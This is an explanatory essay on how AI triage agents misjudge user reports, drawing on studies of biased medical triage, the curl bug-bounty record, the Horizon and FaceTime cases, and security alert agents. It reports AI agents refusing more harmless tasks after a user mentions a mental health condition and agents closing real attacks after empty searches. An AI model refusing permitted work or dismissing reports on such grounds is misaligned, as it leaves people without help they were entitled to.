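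All nine models recommended less intensive care after reading the loaded notes, and a single loaded sentence was enough to shift decisions. Language that doubted patients affected treatment more than language that blamed or insulted them. The effect was greatest for fibromyalgia, a pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm. A patient's stated race, gender or age mattered far less than the loaded language.

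The design calls for some caution because the scoring gave the most points to the most extensive treatment, which is not always the best one. The researchers also turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test. When they increased it for the most affected models, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

The result matters for agents that summarise a report before judging it. An agent might write "user claims the app displayed a private appointment" in its first pass because support staff often write that way. The word "claims" could then lower the report's rating in the second pass, even though the user never expressed any doubt. "The app displayed a private appointment, according to the user" may be little better. Quoting the user's own sentence is probably safest.

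### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that began two days later. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as test results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message contained someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. Each of these four factors had two settings, giving 16 combinations for each of the 60 messages and 960 responses in total. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now.

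The model under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), rating the case as less urgent than it was. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed no doctor.

The 52% comes from only two scenarios. According to the supplementary tables from Ramaswamy and colleagues, the chatbot under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It made no such error in 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The chatbot seems to under-triage emergencies that are still developing. In the asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient's breathing was failing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

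Second-hand opinions, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", markedly affected recommendations in borderline cases, where doctors considered either of two triage levels acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a statement and in 8 of 240 without one. Of these 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. The split may be nearly even because some of the added opinions were false alarms. Almost all the shifted recommendations stayed within the acceptable range. The statements had no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

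In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) reply that the test resembled an exam because it forced the chatbot to choose a letter, told it to use only the information in the message and gave it no chance to ask questions. They tested five other models on 17 scenarios of their own, first in the exam format and then as ordinary messages with no required format. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%.

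The forced letter had a much larger effect on the asthma case. With the medical content unchanged, they ran each model 25 times in each format:

| Model | Correct when forced to choose a letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

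Results with the original study's own prompts were more mixed. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 of 16 asthma messages and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis messages. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the exam instructions from these prompts, some models improved and others got worse. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. They also used two of the tested models to grade the free-text answers.

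The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, but the reply doesn't show that the product is safe. It also does little to weaken the finding about second-hand opinions, since Claude Opus 4.6 was least stable on the messages that contained one. Newer models still under-triage, but at a lower rate. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage on 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory questions for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

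The reply is both reassuring and concerning for the use of triage agents, because they normally have to choose from a short list such as "close", "keep open" or "escalate", and that kind of format produced the errors. A model might describe a report as urgent in a sentence and still select the wrong label. An organisation can have the agent write its recommendation in words before choosing a label, and keep the report open if the two don't match.

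### Stigma towards people with mental illness

Jared Moore and colleagues tested in 2025 whether language models show the same prejudices as the public. They gave the models short descriptions, taken from a long-running American survey, of a fictitious person with schizophrenia, depression, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles. They then asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with that person. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*. Models including GPT-4o and the Llama family showed significant stigma, above all towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, and larger models were not consistently better. The models also responded inappropriately to messages that indicated delusions, and did significantly worse than human therapists.

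Sankar and colleagues then examined the reasoning that eight models wrote before answering, and extended the survey to other conditions such as bipolar disorder. They found stigmatising statements in many responses whose final answer was acceptable. One model accepted a woman with depression into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that an untreatable condition would be a reason to reject her. Another refused to spend an evening with a man who heard voices, citing "potential risks", although nothing in his description suggested violence.

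The count of stigmatising statements is probably too high for triage. It includes statements that the clinicians' scale rates as low in stigma, and cases where a model treated unusual eating or mood as a symptom in descriptions the researchers had written to portray a disorder. All the researchers work for BetterHelp, which sells online therapy and so competes with chatbots. Still, the models' assumptions about danger match well-known public stereotypes, and an agent that made them could treat a frightened customer as a threat.

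None of this measures whether a model believes what a mentally ill person reports. In the closest experiment, *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents ordinary multi-step tasks with a short introduction from the user. One version of the introduction mentioned the user's job and hobbies. Another added the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

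| Model | Score with no introduction | Job and hobbies | Job, hobbies and mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

The extra sentence lowered these models' scores by three to six points. The harmless details about work and films lowered them more, and GPT 5-mini stayed near 75% throughout. Yildirim describes the effects of the disclosure as modest and not always reliable after statistical correction. The agents also refused more of these harmless tasks when the user mentioned a condition.

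No published experiment seems to have varied only a psychiatric label, or only a delusional explanation, in a bug report or complaint. Either change would probably have some effect, given how easily doubt and dramatic language shift medical advice, but the size of that effect is unknown. A strange explanation might even help if it leads the agent to investigate more carefully.

### A valid bug report that Facebook rejected

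People have dismissed reports of real faults because of how they were written, or at least because of how little they contained. In August 2013 Khalil Shreateh, a Palestinian programmer, found that he could post on the Facebook page of someone who was not his friend, which the site should have prevented. He sent the company's bug programme a short report in imperfect English, with a link to a post he had made on the page of a college friend of Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as proof.

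The employee who opened the link saw an error, because only the woman's friends could view her page. Shreateh wrote again to explain, and the employee replied that this was not a bug. Shreateh then used the fault to post on Zuckerberg's page, and an engineer contacted him within minutes. Facebook fixed the fault but refused him the usual reward because he had tested it on real people's accounts.

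Matt Jones, a Facebook engineer, later wrote that the company received hundreds of reports a day, many of them nonsense, and that many of the best came from people with poor English. He conceded that staff should have asked Shreateh for more detail. Shreateh was neither confused nor delusional, and it's hard to tell how much his English mattered compared with the missing instructions for reproducing the bug. The employee also relied on a check that could not have worked, because the viewer's permissions caused the error page whether or not the bug was real.

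### Restating the claim neutrally

One countermeasure is to have a model rewrite the report in plain, neutral language and then score that version. The results depend heavily on how this is done.

Telling a model to disregard the wording is unlikely to work. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two older models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how much this information changed each model's log-odds of answering "yes". An increase of 3.85 in log-odds raises a 50% chance to about 98%.

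| What GPT-4.1 received | Average distance from its answer without race and gender |
|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 |
| A version without them, later in the same conversation | 7.25 |

Instructions to ignore information such as race and gender reduced some of the model's systematic favouring of particular groups, but moved individual answers further from those it gave when it lacked that information. Having the model remove the information and send the edited version to a copy of itself that had not seen the original did work. The editing can still fail, though, and GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the versions it wrote for its copy when told to ignore race and gender.

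A rewrite can also preserve the bias it should remove. Huang and colleagues had models rewrite the loaded medical notes before judging them, which helped less than step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that the models were poor at spotting the language that influenced them. Rewriting can change the content too. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which models shifted the positions that posts took on contested topics, even when told to keep the original meaning.

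A more serious problem is that the strange part of a report may contain the evidence. Suppose a woman writes to the maker of a smart speaker, "Every night at 3:12 it says good morning Daniel. Daniel is my brother. He died in March and he is trying to reach me." A neutral restatement might be "The customer reports unprompted speech from the device at night." The agent matches this to a known fault in which speakers mishear background noise, and closes the report as a duplicate.

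The name and the time would have led a technician to a different cause. Daniel lived in London, where it is 8:12 in the morning when it is 3:12 in New York. He had once linked his account to his sister's speaker, and his morning greeting still plays on it. Whoever now has his phone may be able to control a device in her home. The restatement removed both details along with her delusional explanation.

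A restatement can also hide signs that the person is in danger. "Close my account, I won't need it after Sunday" may become "The customer requests account closure by Sunday", which looks routine. An agent should keep the reporter's exact details in the restatement, use the restatement only to score the claim, and look for signs of danger in the original message.

Human reviewers also need to see the user's original report. In Gourabathina and colleagues' MedPerturb experiment, medical students recommended fewer tests and more care at home when they read an AI-written summary of a case. The models' decisions did not shift in this way, so testing the agent alone would not reveal the problem.

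### Scoring two versions of one report

Paired testing compares an agent's decisions on two versions of a report that contain the same facts in different words. Suppose a company's staff take 200 old reports of real faults and add a delusional explanation to each without changing any fact. The agent wrongly closes 10 of the plain versions and 24 of the altered ones. It closes both versions of 8 reports, only the plain version of 2, and only the altered version of 16. If the wording made no difference, the 18 reports with differing decisions should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would occur by chance only about once in 760 tests.

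Publishing results from the same method would fill the gap in the research. The two versions in each pair could differ only by an added diagnosis in one set, and only by an added strange explanation in another. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers to the same text vary.

Comparing the agent's scores as well as its decisions can also help reveal bias. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* tested whether a history of trauma distorted AI models' diagnoses, a form of diagnostic overshadowing. The bias was clearer when the models rated how likely a diagnosis was than when they had to choose one. If agents act only above a fixed score, as Vercel's do, a bias of a few points could change whether a report near that score stays open.

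An agent can also use pairs on live reports. It scores the original and a plainly worded version in separate conversations, and keeps the report open if the two decisions differ. This catches cases where the wording changed the decision, but the two decisions can agree and still be wrong if the answer is in the account records, as it was for the bank's letters.

### Asking for missing facts

Facebook could have avoided its mistake by asking Shreateh for the steps he had followed. An agent will usually find it more useful to ask what the person observed, such as "What time did the speaker talk, and what did it say?" Asking about the theory ("Why do you think it is your brother?") encourages the person to elaborate on it and may upset them.

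More facts generally improve a model's judgment. In the ChatGPT Health study, adding test results and similar findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from patients who did not need a doctor. The added findings didn't help in emergencies. For diabetic ketoacidosis, 5 of 16 responses under-triaged the patient when the findings were included, and none did when they were left out.

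Extra facts can also keep a model from responding to the most important sentence in a message. Ramaswamy and colleagues included a case of a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the message contained only his symptoms and history, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses. When it also contained normal blood tests, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide, the banner appeared in none. Similarly, an agent that asks a distressed customer for a version number and a screenshot, and finds nothing wrong with either, may have learned nothing about the danger the customer described.

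## When dismissing a report is worth the risk

Asking a reporter for more details takes time, and so does having a person read the answer. An organisation therefore has to decide how unlikely a real problem must be before its agent may close a report without following up.

### The basic rule

Call the cost of reviewing a report R, the cost of missing a real problem M, and the chance that the report describes a real problem p. A review costs R however it turns out. Closing the report costs nothing if there is no problem and M if there is one, which averages out at p × M. Reviewing is therefore the cheaper choice when

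p × M > R, or equivalently p > R/M

A man wrote to his bank that agents in the walls were taking £40 from him every Friday. A clerk can look up his payments in 15 minutes, which costs the bank perhaps £10. If a subscription he cancelled keeps charging him for another year, he loses £2,080. R/M is then about 0.5%, so the lookup is worth doing even if only one such letter in 200 describes a real payment. The strangeness of the letter may well lower p, but p would have to fall below about 0.5% to justify dismissing it.

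His own loss is only part of M. If the same fault takes £40 a week from 99 other customers, M also includes whatever part of their losses reading his letter would prevent. If the others would all complain within a month anyway, an early review saves them about £17,000 in total, and the threshold falls to about 0.05%. M also includes lost trust. Some customers who get a dismissive reply will leave, and others will stop reporting faults, so the bank will learn of the next fault later. Nobody can estimate this loss precisely, but leaving it out treats it as zero.

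If reviewers recognise only half of the real problems they look at, a review prevents half as much harm and the threshold doubles. Closing a message from someone who needed help is also a false dismissal, so the left side of the rule needs a second term, equal to the chance that the writer needs help multiplied by the harm a reader could prevent.

### Ranking reports when time is short

The rule looks at each report alone and assumes that someone is free to review it. Suppose instead that a reviewer who costs £40 an hour has three hours left and four reports waiting:

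| Report | Chance it is real | Cost of missing it | Review time | Expected loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate charge | 90% | £200 | 30 minutes | £360 |
| A missing order for a business customer | 50% | £1,000 | 1 hour | £500 |
| A strange letter about leaked medical appointments | 5% | £40,000 | 2 hours | £1,000 |
| A possible fault in the billing system | 2% | £60,000 | 4 hours | £300 |

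All four reports pass the R/M test, but reviewing them all would take seven and a half hours, which is more than the reviewer has. She can avoid the most expected loss by ranking them on the last column, p × M divided by the review time. She then reads the strange letter, looks into the missing order, and avoids an expected loss of £2,500. If she started with the reports most likely to be real, she would deal with the duplicate charge and the missing order, avoid an expected loss of £680, and not have time to finish either of the others.

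When the queue is full, spending an hour on one report costs the team the value of reviewing the next one. Here that is £360, which is more than the reviewer's wage for the hour. A busy team is therefore right to close reports that a team with spare time should read.

A low-ranked report may wait forever if higher-ranked ones keep arriving. A quicker way to check it can raise its rank. If the agent could cut the work on the possible billing fault from four hours to 30 minutes, that report would be worth £2,400 an hour and would move to the top.

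### The record at curl

In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer tool curl, counts 477 security reports over the first five and a half years of a programme that paid people for finding vulnerabilities in it. The curl team confirmed 73 (15.4%) as vulnerabilities, classed 92 as ordinary bugs and found no fault in 311.

In 2025 the share of reports to curl that were confirmed fell below 5%, according to *Tag Archives*, a collection of Stenberg's posts about the programme. Many reporters were submitting bugs that a chatbot had invented. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and by April the confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%, while reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate, Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Ending the payments may not have caused the recovery, because in early February he thought it had made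 little difference, and AI tools for finding bugs were improving quickly.

Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. Four person-hours per report is a reasonable assumption. If 5% of reports are confirmed, the team reads 20 reports and spends 80 hours for every real vulnerability. At 15%, it spends about 27 hours.

These figures are R divided by p, so they are also the break-even values of M. In 2025, reviewing reports was worthwhile only if missing a vulnerability would do at least 80 hours' worth of harm. By April 2026, that threshold had fallen to 27 hours. The real drop may be smaller, because better reports take longer to assess. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides from October 2026, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each report takes hours to days of work. If the average had doubled to eight hours, each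 confirmed vulnerability would take 53 hours of review at a 15% confirmation rate.

The total workload went up even though each discovery became easier. In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). At four hours each, that is about 14 hours of work a week. By May 2026, it was receiving more than one a day, which would take at least 28 hours a week.

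Later figures are lower but hard to compare. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 findings at once. The team confirmed five (11.1%) as vulnerabilities, as Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining finding would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg says 11.1% is below the average for 2026, but the project had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Counting ordinary bugs as real problems raises the share to 91%. An organisation therefore has to settle on one definition of "real" before it compares p across years.

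In the week to 21 November the team confirmed none of eight new reports, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (21 November 2026). This is weak evidence about the trend, because even if the true confirmation rate were 15%, the team would confirm none of eight reports about 27% of the time.

### How a filter from 2025 would fail in 2026

Suppose the curl team had built a filter from its 2025 reports and left it running. One fault would be that its estimates start from a 5% chance that a report is real. When the true share rises to 15%, the odds that any given report is real rise by a factor of about 3.4, even if every feature of the text is as informative as before. A report that the filter puts at 2% then has a true chance of about 6.4%. If a review takes four hours and a missed vulnerability does 80 hours' worth of harm, the team should read any report with more than a 5% chance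 of being real, but the filter would close this one.

The features would also have stopped indicating a bad report. In mid-2025, Stenberg classed about 20% of submissions as "AI slop", so a rule that closed anything apparently written by AI would have saved a lot of work and probably missed few real vulnerabilities. But Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October 2026, AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months, and that the reports were typically accurate. The old rule would now close every report. If curl received one report a day and 15% were confirmed, the rule would discard about 55 real vulnerabilities a year.

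One of them would probably have been the most serious curl vulnerability in years. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that the company's scanner had found. Stenberg (2026) explains in *A UAF turned RCE* that curl could keep using memory after releasing it, and that a malicious server could fill that memory with its own instructions during a file upload. An attack would need a rare combination of conditions and would most likely just crash the program. Still, the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

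If a filter like this went out of date, the team would notice only that fewer reports were reaching its inbox, because nobody reads the ones the filter closes. Regular human checks on a random sample of closed reports would reveal the problem.

### Why polished writing stopped being a good sign

Reviewers used to have some reason to trust a well-written report. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that clear, orderly reports often came from people who had analysed a problem carefully and could reproduce it. Good writing took effort, and few people would spend it on a fault they had not checked. Language models have removed most of that effort, so trusting a report because it is well written has become risky.

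Investigating a false report can take a lot of time. In May 2025, curl received a report of a new attack on its code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol, with a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts that Stenberg looked into it and found that the function it named did not exist in curl and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it. Before such reports became common, he had observed that the worst reports were the quickest to dismiss, often within minutes, while a long and good-looking report could take ages to disprove.

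For a time, polish even counted against a report. Stenberg told an audience in early 2026 that he recognised AI-written reports by their politeness, perfect English and capital letters in their titles, and that no human would open with an apology. But someone writing in a second language might well ask a chatbot to fix the grammar and make the report more polite, and their report would fail this test. A few months later, the test no longer worked for curl either, because polished reports were mostly right about the bug, though often wrong about whether it endangered anyone.

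A feature of a report is evidence of whether the report is real only if it is more or less common in real reports than in false ones. Polished writing was once more common in real reports. In reports sent to curl in 2025, it was probably more common in false ones, and now that AI helps to write nearly all reports, it is about equally common in both. An agent should therefore give it no weight. It should not trust a chatbot's theory more because the user presents it in fluent paragraphs, or trust a report less because it is written in fragments, even though language models tend to react to such differences.

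### How repeated reports add up

Several weak reports can together make a problem more likely than not. Suppose a problem has a 1% chance of existing, or odds of 1 to 99, and people are twice as likely to report it if it exists as if it doesn't. Each independent report then doubles the odds, so seven reports raise them to 128 to 99, or a chance of about 56%.

| Independent reports | Chance that the problem is real |
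|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

If an agent with a 5% threshold judged each of the seven reports alone, it would give each a 2% chance and close them all. To avoid this, it has to search closed reports for similar ones whenever a new report arrives, and reopen the group once the combined chance passes the threshold. It should match reports by what people observed, because people who see the same fault often explain it differently, as Claude's users did in 2025.

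The doubling works only if the reports are independent, meaning that if the problem does not exist, one person's report makes another's no more likely. Reports prompted by a popular forum post are not independent. If one user writes that a phone maker slows down old phones on purpose and six readers send the company the same accusation, the company learns little more than it did from the first message. If each of the six copies raises the odds by only a tenth, the chance ends up at about 3.5%, far below 56%. But if a reader checks her own phone because of the post and sends in her measurements, the agent should count them as new evidence, even if she repeats the accusation word for word.

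Chatbots create the same dependence, and it is harder to spot because nothing connects the senders except the model. A hundred strangers can ask the same model why their accounts are behaving oddly, receive the same wrong answer and send it to the same company. At curl, people who run the same AI tools on the same code send in duplicate reports of the same flaw. The second report adds little evidence that the flaw is real, since the tool would make the same mistake twice. But it does show that the flaw is easy to find, which raises M because an attacker with the same tool could find it too.

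False reports can also agree because delusions share common themes. People with psychosis very often believe that someone is watching or persecuting them, and many now suspect phones, apps and smart speakers. A company with millions of users should therefore expect regular letters saying that its product spies on people, whether or not it does. Seven such letters in a month are about as likely if the product doesn't spy on people as if it does, so they are very weak evidence of spying.

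Reports of spying are more likely to be true if their number rises clearly above the usual level, though a news story about spying can also cause a rise. They are also more likely to be true if they share a detail that isn't a typical part of such reports. If five of seven people who report spying mention that the microphone light came on just after last Tuesday's update, the company has five observations of something odd that it can test.

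### The Post Office and Horizon

Subpostmasters run most of Britain's local post offices as independent businesses. From around 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable. Many subpostmasters protested that they had taken nothing and that the system must be wrong, but the Post Office trusted the system and demanded the money.

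The Post Office also took people to court. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of subpostmasters wrongfully prosecuted at about 1,000, and reports the public inquiry's conclusion that some senior people at the organisation had known about problems with Horizon. Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, describes bankruptcies, lost homes, broken marriages and long prison terms in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*. BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that at least 59 people contemplated suicide, that ten of them attempted it, and that more than 13 people may have killed themselves.

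The redress schemes give a rough lower limit for M. By early June 2025 the largest had received 9,887 eligible claims, and claimants could accept a fixed £75,000. People with quashed convictions could accept £600,000. Suppose an engineer could have reviewed one branch's records for £1,000. The review would have been worthwhile if the chance of a software fault was above 1.3% with M at £75,000, or above about 0.17% with M at £600,000. Both calculations leave out the other branches that the same fault affected.

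The Post Office had some reason to doubt any single complaint, because a subpostmaster who had stolen money would also blame the computer. Each complaint was therefore weak evidence, but there were a great many, from people in separate towns who mostly did not know each other. Even if each complaint had only doubled the odds of a fault in Horizon, ten would have raised the chance from 1% to about 91%. Many subpostmasters later said that the helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem, which kept them from adding up the evidence themselves. The Post Office had all the complaints but did not add them up either.

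A high chance that Horizon had faults would have meant that a shortfall in its records was no longer proof of theft. It would not have cleared any particular subpostmaster, since a subpostmaster could be dishonest even if the system was faulty.

### The warning about FaceTime

In January 2019, Grant Thompson, a 14-year-old in Arizona, was setting up a group call on FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, when he found that he could hear through a friend's iPhone before the friend had answered. A caller only had to start a call and then add their own number as another participant.

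His mother, Michele Thompson, spent the following week trying to tell Apple by phone, email, fax and social media. Support staff told her to register as a developer so that she could file a bug report, which she did. The flaw became public on 28 January, nine days after her son discovered it, and the news spread quickly online. Apple switched off group calls that evening, released a fix on 7 February, apologised for the delay and credited Grant Thompson with the discovery. New York's attorney general opened an investigation into Apple's slow response.

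Apple failed to get the report to anyone who would test it, though it does not seem to have judged the report false. Someone with two phones could have checked the claim in five minutes. If that test costs $10 and the flaw could do $10 million of harm across all the iPhones in use, the test is worth running as long as the report has at least a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

An agent could easily make the same mistake. A phone company gets messages like "People can listen to me through my iPhone" from people with delusions of surveillance, and an agent that had learned from the company's old messages would give such a report a very low p. The Thompsons' warning differed from those messages because it included steps that anyone could follow.

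### The case for filtering hard

Apple and the Post Office had enough money to investigate, but many teams don't. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg writes that he spends nearly all his working days on security reports, which by May 2026 were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. His wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for curl, so a single report can use up all the time a volunteer has that week. In October, reports rose to around ten a day for several days, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). At four hours each, that is 40 hours of work a day for a team of about seven.

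Sending reports costs far less than reading them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, reading them would cost about $128,000. Contrast Security sells products for this problem, so it has an interest in a dramatic example, but the arithmetic is sound.

R therefore includes the effects of exhausting reviewers as well as the hours a report takes. Exhausted reviewers make worse decisions about other reports, and volunteers who quit review no more of them. In July 2026 the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers recovered, returned to work they had neglected and heard no complaints from paying customers.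 Stenberg ignored one message about a vulnerability sent to his private address. He admits that nobody yet knows whether attackers gained from the pause, though he would be surprised if they had.

Many of the reports also describe minor faults. AI tools find odd combinations of settings that cause a fault no user has ever encountered. If M is smaller than R, a review loses money even when the report is certainly true. The curl team has therefore become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, and Stenberg wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (5 December 2026) that the team had put off a new batch of 25 low-severity findings until after its next release.

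None of this justifies closing a report just because it looks implausible. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a policy that sorts reports by how much harm the flaw could do. Since 26 October, only reports of high or critical severity stay private with the security team. The rest go on a public page where anyone can help assess them. Over the last few years, the team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below high severity, so this first sorting takes little effort. Mistakes are also easier to correct in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) says the team can reassess a report it judged harmless if someone objects with a convincing argument.

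### The case for reading every report of serious harm

The R/M rule itself supports having a person look at every report of serious harm. If a review costs £100 and a missed problem costs £1 million, the threshold for review is 0.01%. No agent can reliably tell from a message whether a report has a 0.005% or a 0.05% chance of being real. When the threshold is far below the agent's margin of error, a low estimate is not a good reason to close the report.

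Some people will claim serious harm to get attention. When curl paid up to $10,000 for a critical vulnerability, Stenberg complained that people labeled every report "critical". If every claim of serious harm gets a full review, reviewers will soon have no time for anything else, including real emergencies.

Guaranteeing every report a first look is much easier than guaranteeing a full review. Ten minutes would have been enough to try the Thompsons' steps, and a similar glance lets the curl team set aside most of its submissions. A volunteer project with too many reports may sometimes be unable to do even this. Publicly pausing submissions, as curl did, is then more honest than rejecting reports automatically, because people know to try again later or go elsewhere. A bank or a phone company can hardly claim that a first look is too much work.

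Sorting by severity works less well at a complaints desk than it does for curl. Stenberg says it is practically unheard of for a security researcher to understate a problem, so his team can let reporters place their own findings in the lower categories. People who are confused, frightened or ashamed often do understate their problems. A customer who writes that she won't need her account after Sunday may be considering suicide, even though she describes only a minor account request.

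## What to check before closing a report

An agent needs stronger evidence to close a report than to escalate it, because usually nobody looks at a wrongly closed report again, while the person who receives a wrongly escalated one can usually spot the mistake within minutes. The R/M rule sets how small the chance of a real problem must be before an agent may close a report, but the agent still has to estimate that chance, and it will rarely find out that an estimate was too low.

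Agents don't seem to apply this higher standard unless their designers build it in. The most detailed evidence comes from computer security, where monitoring software sends staff many alerts about suspicious activity, most of it harmless.

### How five agents missed attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through monitoring software and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Of these, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity such as logging in to email. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs for any further information it needed, and then closed the alert or escalated it.

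All the agents used the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025. They differed in how they organised the work.

| How the agent worked | Attacks it closed |
|---|---|
| Made up to three searches, then decided | 91 (40.4%) |
| Searched, reviewed its own decision and revised it | 115 (51.1%) |
| Made up to five searches, choosing each one in light of the last | 116 (51.6%) |
| Ran three separate investigations and took a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
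| Searched, wrote and answered questions to check its decision, then revised it | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest of the five agents missed the fewest attacks. The one that wrote checking questions missed the most, despite processing more than six times as much text per alert. Of the 225 attacks, 199 were caught by at least one agent, so most were detectable with the tools the agents had.

### Why they closed real attacks

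The agents treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. The agent that ran up to five searches closed 98.6% of attacks when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may mean only that the agent used the wrong search term or looked at the wrong hour.

Closing an alert after a search found no records was no safer than closing one at random. The five agents closed 1,148 alerts this way, and 211 of them, or 18.4%, were attacks, compared with 18.0% of all alerts. The habit looks sensible because most alerts are harmless, so the other 937 closures were correct.

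Agents also made their decisions worse by reviewing them. The self-reviewing agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. The agent with the checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Both reviewed their work in the same conversation where they had done it. The self-reviewing agent made 74 of its 95 changes without first finding any new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read.

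The agents made roughly the same number of searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. For four of the five agents, fewer of the searches made before a closure found anything.

### A redesign with a higher bar for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work as follows:

1. An investigator decides what to search for and can make up to five searches. An ordinary program runs each search and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed to run.
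2. The investigator commits to a proposed decision and lists the evidence for it.
3. A challenger receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal, and for missing evidence that could change it.
4. A judge compares the proposal and the challenge with the evidence. It escalates the alert, closes it or asks for another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

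The judge may close an alert if the evidence gives a harmless explanation for the activity, or if the alert itself contains no sign of attack tools, scanning or unusual behaviour. It cannot close an alert just because the searches found no related threats.

In one case, a user had logged in to an email account seven times in three minutes. The investigator was 95% confident that this was an attack and proposed escalating it. The challenger pointed out that all the logins had succeeded and had come from one address inside the company, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The judge agreed and correctly closed the alert as harmless.

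Tsegai and colleagues found that AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of alerts to humans, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the earlier agents. Most of this extra work was useful, since about 218 of the 230 escalated alerts were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so an agent that escalated only 8.5% of alerts had to miss more than half of them. AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

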